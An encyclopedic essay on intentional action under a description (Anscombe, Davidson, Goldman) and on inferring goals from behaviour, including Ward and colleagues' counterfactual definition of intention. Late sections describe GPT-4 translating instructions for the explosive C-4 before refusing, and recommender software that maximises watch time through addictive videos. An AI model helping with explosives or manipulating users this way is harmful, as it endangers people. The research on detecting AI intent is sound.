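# Intentional action under a description and the inference of goals from behavior

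## One movement, many descriptions

A person can do something on purpose under one description of it and not under another. Philosophers of action say that actions are intentional *under a description*, a phrase from the work of the British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe (1919–2001). The idea matters to anyone who tries to infer what people want from what they do, and computer scientists now build machines that attempt this.

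Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, explained the idea with an invented example. A man moves his arm up and down. His hand is on the handle of a pump, so he is pumping water. The pump feeds the tank of a nearby house, so he is replenishing the house's supply. The water contains poison, so he is poisoning the people who live there. Throughout, his body does only one thing, which is to move his arm up and down. The term "bodily movement" here means that motion, described without mentioning its purpose.

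The man at the pump is also contracting certain muscles and making the handle creak in a certain rhythm. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry, his energetic strokes also scare a squirrel. All of these descriptions of what he is doing are accurate, but he came to the pump to poison a household and has not thought about scaring a squirrel.

### The question "Why?"

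Anscombe uses the question "Why?" to separate the intentional descriptions from the rest. On her account, intentional actions are the ones to which a certain sense of that question applies. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, distinguishes three senses with examples. Someone who asks why you think the cafeteria has french fries today wants evidence, such as a sign on the door. Someone who asks why the lights went out wants a cause, such as a blown fuse. Anscombe means the third sense, in which someone who asks why a lecturer walked out in the middle of class wants the lecturer's reason, which in this example is that he needed more coffee.

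The man at the pump can be asked "Why?" about each description of what he is doing. He is moving his arm to work the pump, working the pump to fill the supply, and filling the supply to poison the household. He can give a reason at each step, so his action is intentional under all of these descriptions. If asked why he is scaring the squirrel, he will reply that he did not know he was. For Anscombe, he is then rejecting the question rather than answering it, so his action is not intentional under that description. Nor are involuntary movements intentional, such as the spasm that sometimes jerks the body as a person falls asleep. But a man who says he is drumming his fingers "for no particular reason" has accepted the question, even though he has little to say in answer, so his drumming is still intentional.

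An agent may be unaware of only a small detail of what he is doing. *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching page from God and the Good Life at the University of Notre Dame, describes a man who knows that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank is oak or that it belongs to Smith. Sawing Smith's plank is the same action as sawing the plank in front of him. *The Intention of Intention* (Millgram, 2026) describes a cook who chops vegetables on a board that still has soap on it. With the same strokes of the knife, he is making a salad intentionally and getting soap into it unintentionally.

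An agent can also know that he is doing something without doing it intentionally. Suppose the man has learned about the poison, and when someone asks why he is poisoning the household, he says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. Anscombe holds that this kind of answer does not mark an intentional action. She also raises the problem of whether he can settle the matter just by saying so.

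Speaks argues that Anscombe's test fails to define the class of intentional actions, and his counterexamples seem right. A patient may learn from a mirror that a machine is swinging her arm in circles. She knows what her arm is doing but isn't doing it intentionally, so Anscombe needs to require a special kind of knowledge, which the agent has without observing herself. That requirement still lets in too much, because a dizzy man can feel himself falling, and feel that the dizziness is the cause, without falling on purpose. These counterexamples do little to undermine a more modest use of the test, which is to take one person's movement and ask which of its true descriptions the person would acknowledge and explain.

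The answers also come in an order. Label the descriptions A (moving his arm), B (operating the pump), C (replenishing the supply) and D (poisoning the inhabitants). Each description after A gives the intention with which the man does the previous one. Anscombe notes that D can serve as the intention of A or B just as well as of C, so if asked why he is moving his arm, he could answer that he is poisoning the inhabitants. The series runs from means to end. As Michael Thompson observes in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), this reverses the order in which the man would have planned it, starting from the deaths he wants and working back to something he can do with his arm.

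The man's own understanding of what leads to what connects the series. According to Anscombe, someone who does one thing in order that another should happen must treat "but if you do that, it won't happen" as an objection to having that intention. Millgram recalls her example of a man who says he is going upstairs to get his camera while knowing that it is in the basement. His answer has the right grammar, but nobody can make sense of it without further explanation.

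The same condition limits how far the series of descriptions can extend. In the full version of the pump case, the people in the house are political leaders, and the man hopes that their deaths will clear the way for a better world. On Millgram's reading, changing the government can still count as something the man is doing at the pump, because he has a working idea of how the pumping brings it about. He has no such idea of how the pumping would bring about utopia, so that remains something he hopes for rather than something he is doing.

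The poisoning depends on later events, but other wider descriptions need not. Millgram quotes a later example of Anscombe's in which someone puts ink on paper, and in doing so writes, signs his name, joins a petition, takes part in a campaign to have prisoners tortured, keeps a promise, and avoids trouble with the conspirators who extracted the promise. Most of these descriptions are true as soon as the signature is complete. They depend on the surroundings of the movement, which here are a language, a legal system, and the signer's earlier promise.

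### Swapping one description for another

Oedipus intentionally strikes a man on the road. The man is his father, but Oedipus doesn't know this, so he does not intentionally strike his father. Yet the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry stresses that striking the man and striking his father were the same blow.

When two expressions refer to the same thing, a speaker can normally swap one for the other without making a true sentence false. If Oedipus struck the man hard, and the man was his father, then Oedipus struck his father hard. The same is true of "at noon" and "with a stick", but not of "intentionally". Oedipus can intentionally strike the man without intentionally striking his father, just as he can believe that the man is a stranger without believing that his father is a stranger. Philosophers call such contexts *intensional* (with an s), meaning that the truth of the whole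 sentence depends on how it refers to a thing as well as on which thing it refers to.

So a blow is intentional or not only under a description, whereas it is hard or soft however it is described. Anscombe considers whether intention might be a style of moving, as sadness is a style of facial expression. Speaks reports her answer that an action can be intentional under one description and not under another, which is not true of a face's sadness. An observer who inspects the movement more closely, expecting intention to be one of its visible features, is looking for the wrong sort of thing.

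The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the idea its other standard example in 1963, in a passage quoted in Pfeifer's *Actions and Other Events* (1989). A man comes home, flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man did not alert the prowler intentionally, but alerting the prowler was still something he did, Davidson argues, because the same event was intentional under another description, "flipping the switch". An event that is not intentional under any description, such as a sleeper's arm rising because someone tickles him, is not an action.

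Joel Feinberg, another American philosopher, named the pattern the *accordion effect* in 1965. Once a person has done something intentionally, a speaker can stretch the description of it to include its consequences, or squeeze it until only the movement is left. The same man can be said to have moved his finger, flipped the switch, lit the room, or alerted the prowler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Davidson's conclusion that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." A description can include results the agent did not foresee as easily as results he wanted, so the fact that a consequence fits into a true description of what someone did is no evidence that he aimed at it.

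### One action or several?

Anscombe asked whether the man at the pump performs four actions or one. She answered that he performs one, moving his arm, which in these circumstances is operating the pump, replenishing the supply and poisoning the household. Davidson agreed. Pfeifer borrows the names "unifiers" for philosophers who count one action and "multipliers" for those who count four.

Davidson had an argument from grammar for treating actions as single events. If Donald buttered the toast in the bathroom at midnight, it follows that he buttered the toast in the bathroom, and also that he buttered the toast. The inference is easy to account for if the first sentence says that there is an event with several properties:

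∃x (Buttering(x) ∧ By(x, Donald) ∧ Object(x, toast) ∧ Location(x, bathroom) ∧ Time(x, midnight))

What remains after removing the last clause, or the last two, must still be true. In the same way, a unifier can say of the pump case that there is an event x that is a moving of an arm, a pumping and a scaring of a squirrel. But "Intentional(x)" cannot simply be added to the list, because x would then be both intentional and a scaring, and the man would have scared the squirrel intentionally. So the unifier has to apply "intentionally" to an event together with a description of it.

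Alvin Goldman counted acts differently in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970). He defined an act as an agent's exemplifying a property at a time, and held that two acts are identical only if they have the same agent, property and time. Moving an arm, pumping and poisoning are different properties, so the man performs a different act in each case. This handles the case of Oedipus neatly, since he performs one act that is intentional (striking the man) and another that is not (striking his father).

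The strongest objection to the unifiers concerns time. In Pfeifer's version, Donald shoots Alvin at noon and Alvin dies of the wound at midnight. The death comes twelve hours after the shooting, but it sounds false to say that it comes twelve hours after the killing. If the shooting is the killing, whatever is true of one must be true of the other. Goldman adds that pulling the trigger caused the gun to fire, whereas killing Alvin did not. He also points to the word "by". A man turns on the light by flipping the switch but does not flip the switch by turning on the light, whereas identity holds in both directions.

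Unifiers have replies, but none has settled the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares the killing case to "a man married his widow", which sounds absurd but is true, since she became his widow only later. Perhaps the noon shooting likewise can be described as a killing only once midnight comes. In the introduction to *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) says that he has abandoned his first solution to the timing puzzle for another, though he still prefers the first to the radical alternatives.

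Multipliers have a different problem, which is that they count too many acts. On their view, pumping, pumping while smiling and pumping at noon are three properties, so a man who smiles as he pumps at noon has done three pumpings. Anscombe said that this was like treating the author of *David Copperfield* and the author of *Bleak House* as two men when both are Dickens. Multipliers must also reject the harmless-looking inference from "the man's pumping occurred at noon" to "the man's pumping is the man's pumping at noon". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry leaves it doubtful that multipliers can do more than accept the odd result.

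Beardsley (1975) took an intermediate position in *Actions and Events*. He held that two acts are distinct when the second consists in causing something by means of the first, and are otherwise the same. He also had a practical reason to care how acts are counted, and Pfeifer quotes his example of a woman who shot her boyfriend outside a bar in New Jersey. She received ten years for manslaughter, seven for possessing a deadly weapon and another seven for possessing one with intent to injure. Beardsley asked how each possession could be a separate crime with its own punishment if the two were one action.

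### How one act generates another

Whether or not the man really performs four acts, Goldman had to explain why they belong together, since they are plainly not unrelated things that he happens to do at once. He called the relation between them *generation*. The man does the higher act by, or in, doing the lower one, and no act generates itself. Goldman distinguished four kinds of generation, and Pfeifer gives his examples.

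| Kind of generation | What links the two acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The first act has an effect, and the second act consists in causing that effect | By flipping a switch, someone turns on the light |
| Conventional | A rule makes the first act count as the second in the right circumstances | By putting an arm out of the car window, a driver signals a turn |
| Simple | The circumstances alone make the second act follow, with no rule or causal link | By jumping 6 feet 3 inches after George has jumped 6 feet, someone outjumps George |
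| Augmentation | The second description is the first with a detail of manner or circumstance added | In running a mile at 8 miles per hour, someone runs a mile |

The word "in" in the augmentation row marks what the fuller description entails, but in Goldman's scheme the plain run generates the run at 8 miles per hour.

Pfeifer doubts that the scheme does everything Goldman wanted. Goldman defines killing Alvin as causing his death, but pulling the trigger also caused his death. It is therefore unclear what distinguishes the two acts, and Goldman's theory seems to share the unifiers' causal problem. The classification is still useful because it shows how many sorts of fact can turn one description into another. An observer can tell that a driver has turned on the headlights by looking for an effect. To know that the driver has signaled a turn, the observer has to know a traffic rule, and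 to know that a jumper has beaten George, the observer has to know how far George jumped. Goldman also counted the agent's state of mind among the circumstances. A man who dangles a line in the water is fishing if he hopes to catch a fish, and an observer can't learn that he has this hope by inspecting the line.

Goldman drew the results as trees, which start from the bodily movement and can branch. In Pfeifer's drawing of the shooting, killing Alvin generates both Donald's taking revenge and his doing the right thing, and Donald does neither of these by doing the other. The pump case also branches. One branch leads through the pumping to the poisoning, and another leads to the frightened squirrel. Anscombe's series A to D follows a single path through such a tree, but the tree's shape does not show which path the man has in mind.

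An observer therefore gains little from settling how to count actions, since there are equally many candidates to choose from either way. If the unifiers are right, there is one event at the pump, and the observer has to find out under which of its descriptions the man intends it. If the multipliers are right, there are several acts, and the observer has to find out which of them he intends. The philosopher Jennifer Hornsby makes it easy to translate between the two views. She reserves "action" for the particular event and speaks separately of the *things done*, so considering different descriptions of Mary's action is just considering different things Mary did, such as flipping the switch and turning on the light.

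### A machine at the pump

Suppose the observer is a machine. We will call it the *learner* and the person it watches the *demonstrator*. The learner has a camera on the pump and a few sensors in the house, and its task is to infer what the demonstrator wants.

At each moment the learner records the height of the handle, the level of the water in the tank, the amount of poison in the water, and whether there is a squirrel in the tree. This record is a *state*. Between one state and the next the demonstrator makes a move, such as pushing the handle down, pulling it up or walking away. Engineers usually call these moves "actions", but the word is misleading here because what action the man is performing is unknown. A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of states and the moves made in them, such as handle up, push, handle down, pull.

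The moves in a trajectory come from the agent's *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each move in each state. The man's policy might make another stroke very likely whenever the tank is below the brim, and walking away likely once it is full. A *reward function* represents what an agent wants by scoring states or moves. It bases these scores on *features*, the properties of the situation that the learner can represent, such as the water level. If the learner cannot represent poison, through a sensor or otherwise, then no reward function it considers can represent poison as the goal.

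The inference from behavior to wants is usually called *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward function and the machine searches for a policy that earns a high reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner is given the demonstrator's behavior and looks for a reward function that would account for it. This requires an assumption about how rewards produce behavior, for example that people mostly choose moves that their own reward function scores highly.

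Three reward functions for the man at the pump correspond to three different answers to "Why?" One gives a point for every liter in the tank. Another gives points only when the people in the house fall ill. A third gives a point for every hour at the handle, because the man draws an hourly wage. Given suitable facts about the poison and the wage, all three would lead him to make the strokes that the camera recorded this afternoon. The illness may appear in the trajectory some days later, but it would not show which reward function is his, because the household would have fallen ill whether he was a murderer or a careless employee.

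The learner could still find out more by watching on other days, seeing what the man does when the poison runs out, or asking him. But it cannot infer the answer from the strokes alone, and the same problem arises with more ordinary movements. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry describes a woman who moves her head, perhaps to indicate agreement or perhaps to shake an insect off her ear. A camera could track her head to the millimeter and record that the insect flew away and that the person opposite took the movement as a yes. The record would include both effects as things she brought about, but it would not show which description she was acting under.

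## What makes a description the intended one

A recording of the man at the pump fits several descriptions of what he is doing, and he intends only some of them. Philosophers disagree about what determines which ones he intends. It might be what caused his arm to move, his own understanding of what he is doing, or what he would have done in different circumstances. The disagreement matters to an observer because these facts leave different kinds of evidence.

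### The reason that caused the action

Davidson gave the causal answer in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). On his account, a person acts for a reason when he wants something, believes that what he is doing will get it, and acts because of that desire and belief. Davidson called the desire and belief together the *primary reason*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there.

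Larry also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either reason would make sense of his walk to the shop, but suppose that he went for the haircut and not for the soda. What makes this true, given that he had both desires and both beliefs? Davidson answers that the desire for a haircut caused Larry to go and the desire for a soda did not. Philosophers who deny that reasons are causes need another way to distinguish the reason Larry acted on from the one he merely had. This problem is now called *Davidson's challenge*.

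Some of his opponents thought that a reason could not be a cause. A. I. Melden argued that causes must be logically independent of their effects, but nobody counts as signaling a turn intentionally unless he wants to signal a turn. The reply is that Melden confuses events with the words for them. Nothing counts as sunburn unless the sun caused it, but the sun and the burn are still separate.

The causal answer also explains why the man who flips the switch intentionally lights the room but does not intentionally alert the prowler. He wants light and believes that flipping the switch will provide it, but nothing he wants or believes explains his alerting the prowler.

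If Davidson is right, someone watching Larry is looking for a cause and can use the usual methods to find it. They can check whether Larry visits Gus when his hair is long or when the weather is hot, and whether he turns back if a friend hands him a cream soda on the way. A single recording of the walk would not help, since it would look the same whichever desire caused it.

Davidson later had to add to this account because a person can intend something without having done anything about it yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* entry gives the example of a reviewer who intends to write a book review but has yet to open the book. An observer would have no behavior from which to infer this intention. Desires and beliefs don't seem to be enough to explain it either, since, as the philosopher Michael Bratman argued, they don't settle what someone will do. I may want clean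 teeth and believe that a dentist would clean them, but I won't set off until I intend to go. Most later philosophers of action have therefore treated intention as a state of mind in its own right.

A harder problem is that a desire can cause a movement that would satisfy it without the person making that movement on purpose. Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. Davidson also described a man who shoots at someone and misses. The shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The man fired on purpose and wanted the victim dead, yet he does not seem to have killed him intentionally.

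Philosophers call these *deviant* causes, because the right states of mind lead to the right result by the wrong route. Davidson doubted that anyone could say in general what the right route is. For the pigs, a promising proposal is that the result has to come about roughly as the agent planned, and the plan did not include a stampede. For the climber, several philosophers require the agent to keep adjusting to circumstances as he moves. Someone letting go on purpose would have opened his hands differently if the rope had been stickier, and would have dealt with a safety latch if he had noticed one still holding the rope to his hips. The unnerved climber would have done neither. Harry Frankfurt drew the more general lesson that it matters whether the agent is guiding the movement as it happens, and not only what came before it.

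An observer can look for signs of guidance. If the pump handle sticks and the man leans on it harder, he is pumping on purpose. But he would do this whether he wanted to fill the tank or kill the household. To tell these goals apart, the observer needs an obstacle that blocks only one of them, such as a filter in the pipe that removes the poison and lets the water through.

### Practical knowledge and the two shopping lists

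Anscombe denied that an intention is a cause in Davidson's sense. The man at the pump knows what he is doing and what he is doing it for without observing himself or reviewing his desires to find out which one is moving his arm. She called this *practical knowledge* and described it, in a phrase from Thomas Aquinas, as "the cause of what it understands". "Cause" here has an old sense that includes whatever makes a thing the kind of thing it is. Someone who directs a building's construction only by giving orders, without seeing the site or receiving reports, has this kind of knowledge. If the builders follow his orders, he knows what they are building because he decided it.

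On this view, a description is the intended one because of its place in the order of means and ends that the agent has in mind. The man knows that he is working the pump to fill the supply, and this knowledge is part of what makes his movement a case of filling the supply. An observer who wants to know this order has to work it out, which the man did not have to do.

Anscombe illustrated the difference with two shopping lists in section 32 of *Intention*. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if the shopper's list has "butter" on it and he buys margarine, he has made a mistake in what he bought, and he cannot fix it by changing the word on his list. If the detective's list has "butter" on it when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in what the detective wrote, and he should correct his list.

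A learner that watches a demonstrator is like a detective who lists what a shopper puts in his basket. If the shopper wants butter but picks up margarine by mistake, the learner's record should say margarine. But the learner's task is to infer what was on the shopper's own list, and an accurate record of the basket can lead it to the wrong answer. If it treats every mismatch between its hypothesis and the shopper's behavior as its own error, it will revise "he wants butter" to "he wants margarine" and never find out that he picked up the wrong tub. An engineer can build in an allowance for the demonstrator's mistakes, but she has to decide how large to make it, and the record of the basket doesn't contain that information.

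Some later behavior would help show what the man intended. If he looks in the bag at home and goes back to the shop to exchange the margarine, he shows that he counts buying it as a mistake. He could also say what he meant to buy, although people don't always report their own reasons reliably. Both kinds of evidence are about his list rather than his purchases, and the detective could miss both if he stopped watching at the checkout.

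### What the agent would have done otherwise

*Teleologists* reject Davidson's causal answer and try to meet his challenge in another way. They hold that explaining an action by its goal is different from reporting its cause. Guido Löhrer and Scott Sehon, who defend this view, give the example of Mary, who eats asparagus, which is both healthy and delicious. Suppose she would have eaten it even if it had not been delicious, but would not have eaten it if it had not been healthy. Then she ate it because it is healthy. By the same test, Larry went to Gus for a haircut, since he would have gone even if Gus had run out of soda, but would have stayed at home if Gus had stopped cutting hair.

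Sehon has a more general version, described in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his *Free Will and Action Explanation*. If someone is doing B in order to reach goal G, then, other things being equal, she would have done C instead if G had required C. For example, if Gus had moved across the street, Larry would have crossed the street. Sehon also requires that the behavior be a sensible way to reach the goal, given the person's circumstances and beliefs, and that the goal be of value to her. In *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values* (2016), Löhrer likewise explains actions by the values they realize. The value requirement lets an observer discard some hypotheses early. Few people see any value in frightening squirrels, so that is an unlikely goal for the pumping man. But the observer is relying on his own view of what people value, which could be wrong about this man.

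Counterfactuals can fail to identify the goal a person acted on. Suppose that Larry, on learning that Gus no longer cuts hair, would have remembered the soda and gone anyway. He still actually went for the haircut, even though he would have gone without the prospect of one, and the soda was only a backup reason. Löhrer (2006) reviewed the debate in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen* and called it a stalemate, because causalists have no causal account of what makes a cause deviant and teleologists have trouble with counterfactual situations.

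The stalemate matters less to an observer than to the philosophers. Both sides would want to know what Larry does on the day Gus's scissors break, but they disagree about how to explain it. Davidson would explain it by a desire that causes movement, and Sehon by the fact that Larry's behavior has a goal.

Anscombe can use the same evidence. Besides the objection "it won't happen", she gives a second way of contradicting an intention, which Dario Compagno quotes in a paper in Codognato and Dozzi's *Anscombe and Practices* (2024). If someone is doing P to bring about Q, we can tell him that Q will happen whether he does P or not. This suggests an experiment in which we give the person Q without his having to do P and see whether he still does P.

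A *counterfactual test*, as we will use the term, is any question about what an agent would have done if one circumstance had been different. Compagno applies it to smoking, which gives people pleasure and damages their lungs. Because the two effects occur together, a study of who smokes and what happens to them cannot show which effect smokers seek. But smokers would quit if cigarettes stopped giving pleasure, and they would not quit if cigarettes stopped damaging their lungs. Lung damage is a *side effect* of smoking, a result that the agent foresees but pursues neither as an end (for its own sake) nor as a means (for the sake of something else).

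Changes in the weather can sometimes help an observer test which effect of an action is intended. A fire gives both heat and light, and an observer may suspect that people light their fireplaces for the heat. Compagno suggests checking whether they also light them in summer, when the room is already warm. The observer should also compare bright and dark rooms at the same temperature, in case the motive is light. This method works only if the intended effect really occurs. If a man performs magical rites to stay healthy, the rites have no effect on his health, so Compagno's method can't detect his intention. The observer must also have already decided that he is watching an action, since a thermostat also turns on the heating only when the room is cold.

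### A formal definition

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that computer scientists have no agreed definition of intention, and that Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown, in their textbook on multi-agent systems, called the attempt to define it formally "the road to hell". In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) nonetheless proposed a formal definition based on a counterfactual test. In their informal version, an agent intends to cause an outcome with one action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were it certain to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway.

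In their main example of a side effect, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose the insurance payment is worth 10 to Bob, losing the garage is worth −3, and the loss of Alice's car, which he minds a little, is worth −1. Burning the garage is then worth 10 − 3 − 1 = 6 to him, and leaving it alone is worth 0. The test is to hold an outcome of the fire fixed, so that it happens whether or not Bob burns the garage, and check whether he would then do at least as well by leaving the garage alone.

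| Outcome held in place | Value to Bob of burning the garage | Value to Bob of leaving it alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| The car is destroyed | 6 | −1 |
| The insurance pays | 6 | 10 |
| Both | 6 | 9 |

Bob does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway. He does intend to collect the insurance money, because he would leave the garage alone if the payout were certain anyway. He would also have no motive if both outcomes were certain, but the car's destruction contributes nothing to this, and a side effect should not count as intended just because it is grouped with a goal. Ward and colleagues therefore require the set of outcomes to be as small as possible.

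The full definition uses a causal model, a diagram of variables with equations for how each depends on others. One variable is the agent's decision, and others are *utilities*, which serve as a reward function. A *setting* fixes everything in the model that is left to chance. The agent follows a policy π, and REF(π) is a set of policies that it could have followed instead. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes of the variables O in setting e when the following conditions hold.

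1. There is a set of variables Y that includes O. For each variable in Y there is a set of settings, and e belongs to the sets for all the variables in O. (W stands for all these sets of settings together.)
2. For some alternative policy π̂ in REF(π),

E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π̂[ΣU_{Y_π|W}]

3. No smaller choice of Y or of the sets of settings would satisfy the inequality.

The left side of the inequality is the total utility that the agent expects from its actual policy. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative policy if, in the settings in W, the variables in Y still took the values that the actual policy would have given them. When the right side is at least as large, those values were the agent's reason for preferring its policy to the alternative. In Bob's case, Y contains only the insurance payment, and the inequality is 6 ≤ 10.

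The definition allows Y to be larger than O because people often act for several reasons at once. In another of the paper's examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends, and to reduce her taxes, but she would not give for any one of these reasons alone. Suppose each benefit is worth 2 to her and the donation costs her 3, so giving is worth 6 − 3 = 3. If she could have one benefit without giving, she would still give, because not giving would be worth only 2. If she could have any two without giving, not giving would be worth 4, and she would keep her money. Each benefit therefore belongs to a smallest set that removes her motive, so she intends all three. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter, but she doesn't intend to receive it because it belongs to no such set.

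The sets of settings account for luck. Suppose software that recommends videos scores a point whenever the user keeps watching, even if the user has fallen asleep with the app running. Its choice of video makes no difference when the user is asleep, so by this definition it does not intend the watching in those settings, but it does in settings where an addictive video kept the user there. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can only intend what it can influence according to its own model of the world.

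### From utilities to behavior

An observer usually can't look up an agent's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioral definition. They represent the agent by a function Γ, which gives the policy that the agent adopts in any version of its environment. If M is the actual environment, the agent behaviorally intends the outcomes when

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M_{Y_π|W})

The agent changes its policy when someone guarantees those outcomes, and again no smaller set of outcomes or settings would be enough to change it. Suppose the insurance company pays Bob by mistake before he has struck a match, and he puts the matches away. The observer can conclude that his goal was the money without knowing how much he valued it.

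They prove that the two definitions agree under two conditions. The agent must be *robustly optimal*, meaning that it adopts a policy with the highest expected utility in every altered version of its environment. It must also follow its policy instead of the alternative only when it gains strictly more by doing so. To see why, suppose first that the agent did not intend an outcome but switches policies when that outcome is held in place. Its old policy is still strictly better than the new one, so a robustly optimal agent would not have switched. Now suppose that the agent did intend the outcome. With that outcome held in place, the alternative is at least as good as the old policy. If the alternative is better, an optimal agent switches. If the two are equal, the agent switches because it no longer gains anything by keeping the old policy.

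People are not robustly optimal. A smoker who no longer enjoys cigarettes may keep smoking out of habit, and Bob may still burn down his garage because he hasn't checked his bank account. An observer who saw no change in their behavior would wrongly conclude that the smoker had not smoked for pleasure and that Bob had not wanted the money.

The observer also needs a model that matches what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues discuss an old philosophical example in which Louis, driving to his uncle's house to kill him, is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Like Oedipus, Louis does not know who his victim is. In a model of Louis's beliefs, "the pedestrian dies" and "my uncle dies" are different variables. An observer who knows who the pedestrian is may use a single variable for both and wrongly conclude that Louis carried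 out his plan.

The first test of the behavioral definition used CoinRun, a video game in which the player normally finds a coin at the far right of each level. A program from earlier research had been trained on this version of the game. When the coin was placed directly in front of it, the program still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin could not by itself explain why it ran to the right. A program trained with coins in many places did change course when the coin was close, so on the behavioral definition it had intended to get the coin. A complete test would have checked every combination of outcomes, which was not feasible.

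Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They gave it a situation, changed the situation so that some outcome was already certain, and checked whether the meaning of its reply changed. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not attempt self-treatment. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to seek medical help. In another exchange, they told it to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said "banana", but not when the user said "apple". When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it worked toward "monkey" first and then "banana".

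In one exchange, GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but it refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Read literally, the behavioral definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make an explosive, which seems wrong. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, in which case it had no such intention. Or it may have known all along, and the new sentence may have led it to put more weight on avoiding harm, in which case the teaching may have been intentional. On either explanation, the added sentence not only fixed whether the user knew how to make C-4 but also changed what GPT-4 recognized or how it weighed harm. This problem can arise whenever the experimenter can change the situation only by describing it differently. Ward and colleagues offer these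 exchanges as demonstrations and leave open how far GPT-4 is the kind of agent that their theorem describes.

### An earlier definition and its choice of alternatives

Ward and colleagues built on the two-step definition of intention in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). An agent intends to *affect* a variable if some alternative action would be at least as good as his own once that variable (and perhaps some others) were held at the value his action would give it. He intends to *bring about* a particular value if he intends to affect the variable, thinks the value possible, and prefers it to the other values he thinks possible. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives. If the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death,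 because he preferred that the patient live.

Ward and colleagues object that the agent may have had no power over the best possible outcome. Suppose that the video software gets its highest score when the user falls asleep with the app running. By the 2018 definition, it then intends the watching only when the user has fallen asleep, and not when it produced the watching by choosing an addictive video. This seems backwards, and the 2024 definition corrects it by making intention depend on the settings in which the agent's choice made a difference.

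Both definitions compare the agent's action with a reference set of alternatives, and changing this set can change which outcomes count as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a man with two job offers. Both jobs pay $1,000, which he values at 5. One would also impress his girlfriend, which he values at 3, and the other would please his parents, which he values at 2. He values working itself at −1. He takes the job that impresses his girlfriend, for a total of 7. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, because he would stay at home only if he could have both without working. If the alternative is the job his parents wanted, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way.

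This test seems to fit how people explain themselves, since "Why did you take a job?" and "Why did you take that job?" call for different answers. But a recording of the man at work doesn't show which alternative he had in mind, so an observer who applies the test has to supply one.

### The two bombers

Bratman's best-known test for theories of intention, from *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), concerns two pilots who want to help win a war. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school and kill the children in it, to demoralize the enemy population and make the enemy surrender. Strategic Bomber plans to destroy a munitions factory. He knows that the explosion will also kill the children in a school next door. He has worried about this and decided that destroying the factory is worth it.

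The pilots may drop the same bombs and kill the same number of children, but the counterfactual test distinguishes their intentions. Suppose the children were certain to die anyway. Terror Bomber would have no reason to fly, since the deaths would serve his purpose without his bombs, but Strategic Bomber would still have to destroy the factory. So Terror Bomber intends the deaths as a means, while for Strategic Bomber they are a side effect. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) quotes another test that gives the same result. By this test, people intend an effect if they would consider their action a failure without it. If the children somehow survived, Terror Bomber would consider his mission a failure, while Strategic Bomber might be relieved.

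Bratman points to evidence that an observer could have before either pilot takes off, because an intention shapes a person's other plans in a way that a foreseen side effect doesn't. Suppose each pilot is also considering a troop movement that would help the war effort but lead the enemy to evacuate the children. Terror Bomber has to rule it out to keep to his plan, while Strategic Bomber has no such reason to rule it out.

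Some would say that Strategic Bomber kills the children intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* entry holds that a man who keeps pumping for his wages after learning of the poison poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires the harm. This view disagrees with Anscombe's and separates what someone does intentionally from what he intends. Lawyers similarly distinguish *direct* intent, where the person wants the result, from *indirect* intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what he wants. Someone who blows up an airplane for the insurance money has indirect intent to kill the passengers. Ward and colleagues define only direct intent, so a result of "not intended" on their test does not settle whether anyone is to blame.

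The philosopher Jonathan Bennett raised a different problem in his 1980 Tanner Lectures. Terror Bomber's plan requires only that the enemy population believe the children are dead until the war is over. If the children then turned out to be alive, the plan would have worked just as well. So perhaps he intends only that they *seem* dead, and their deaths are as much a side effect for him as they are for Strategic Bomber.

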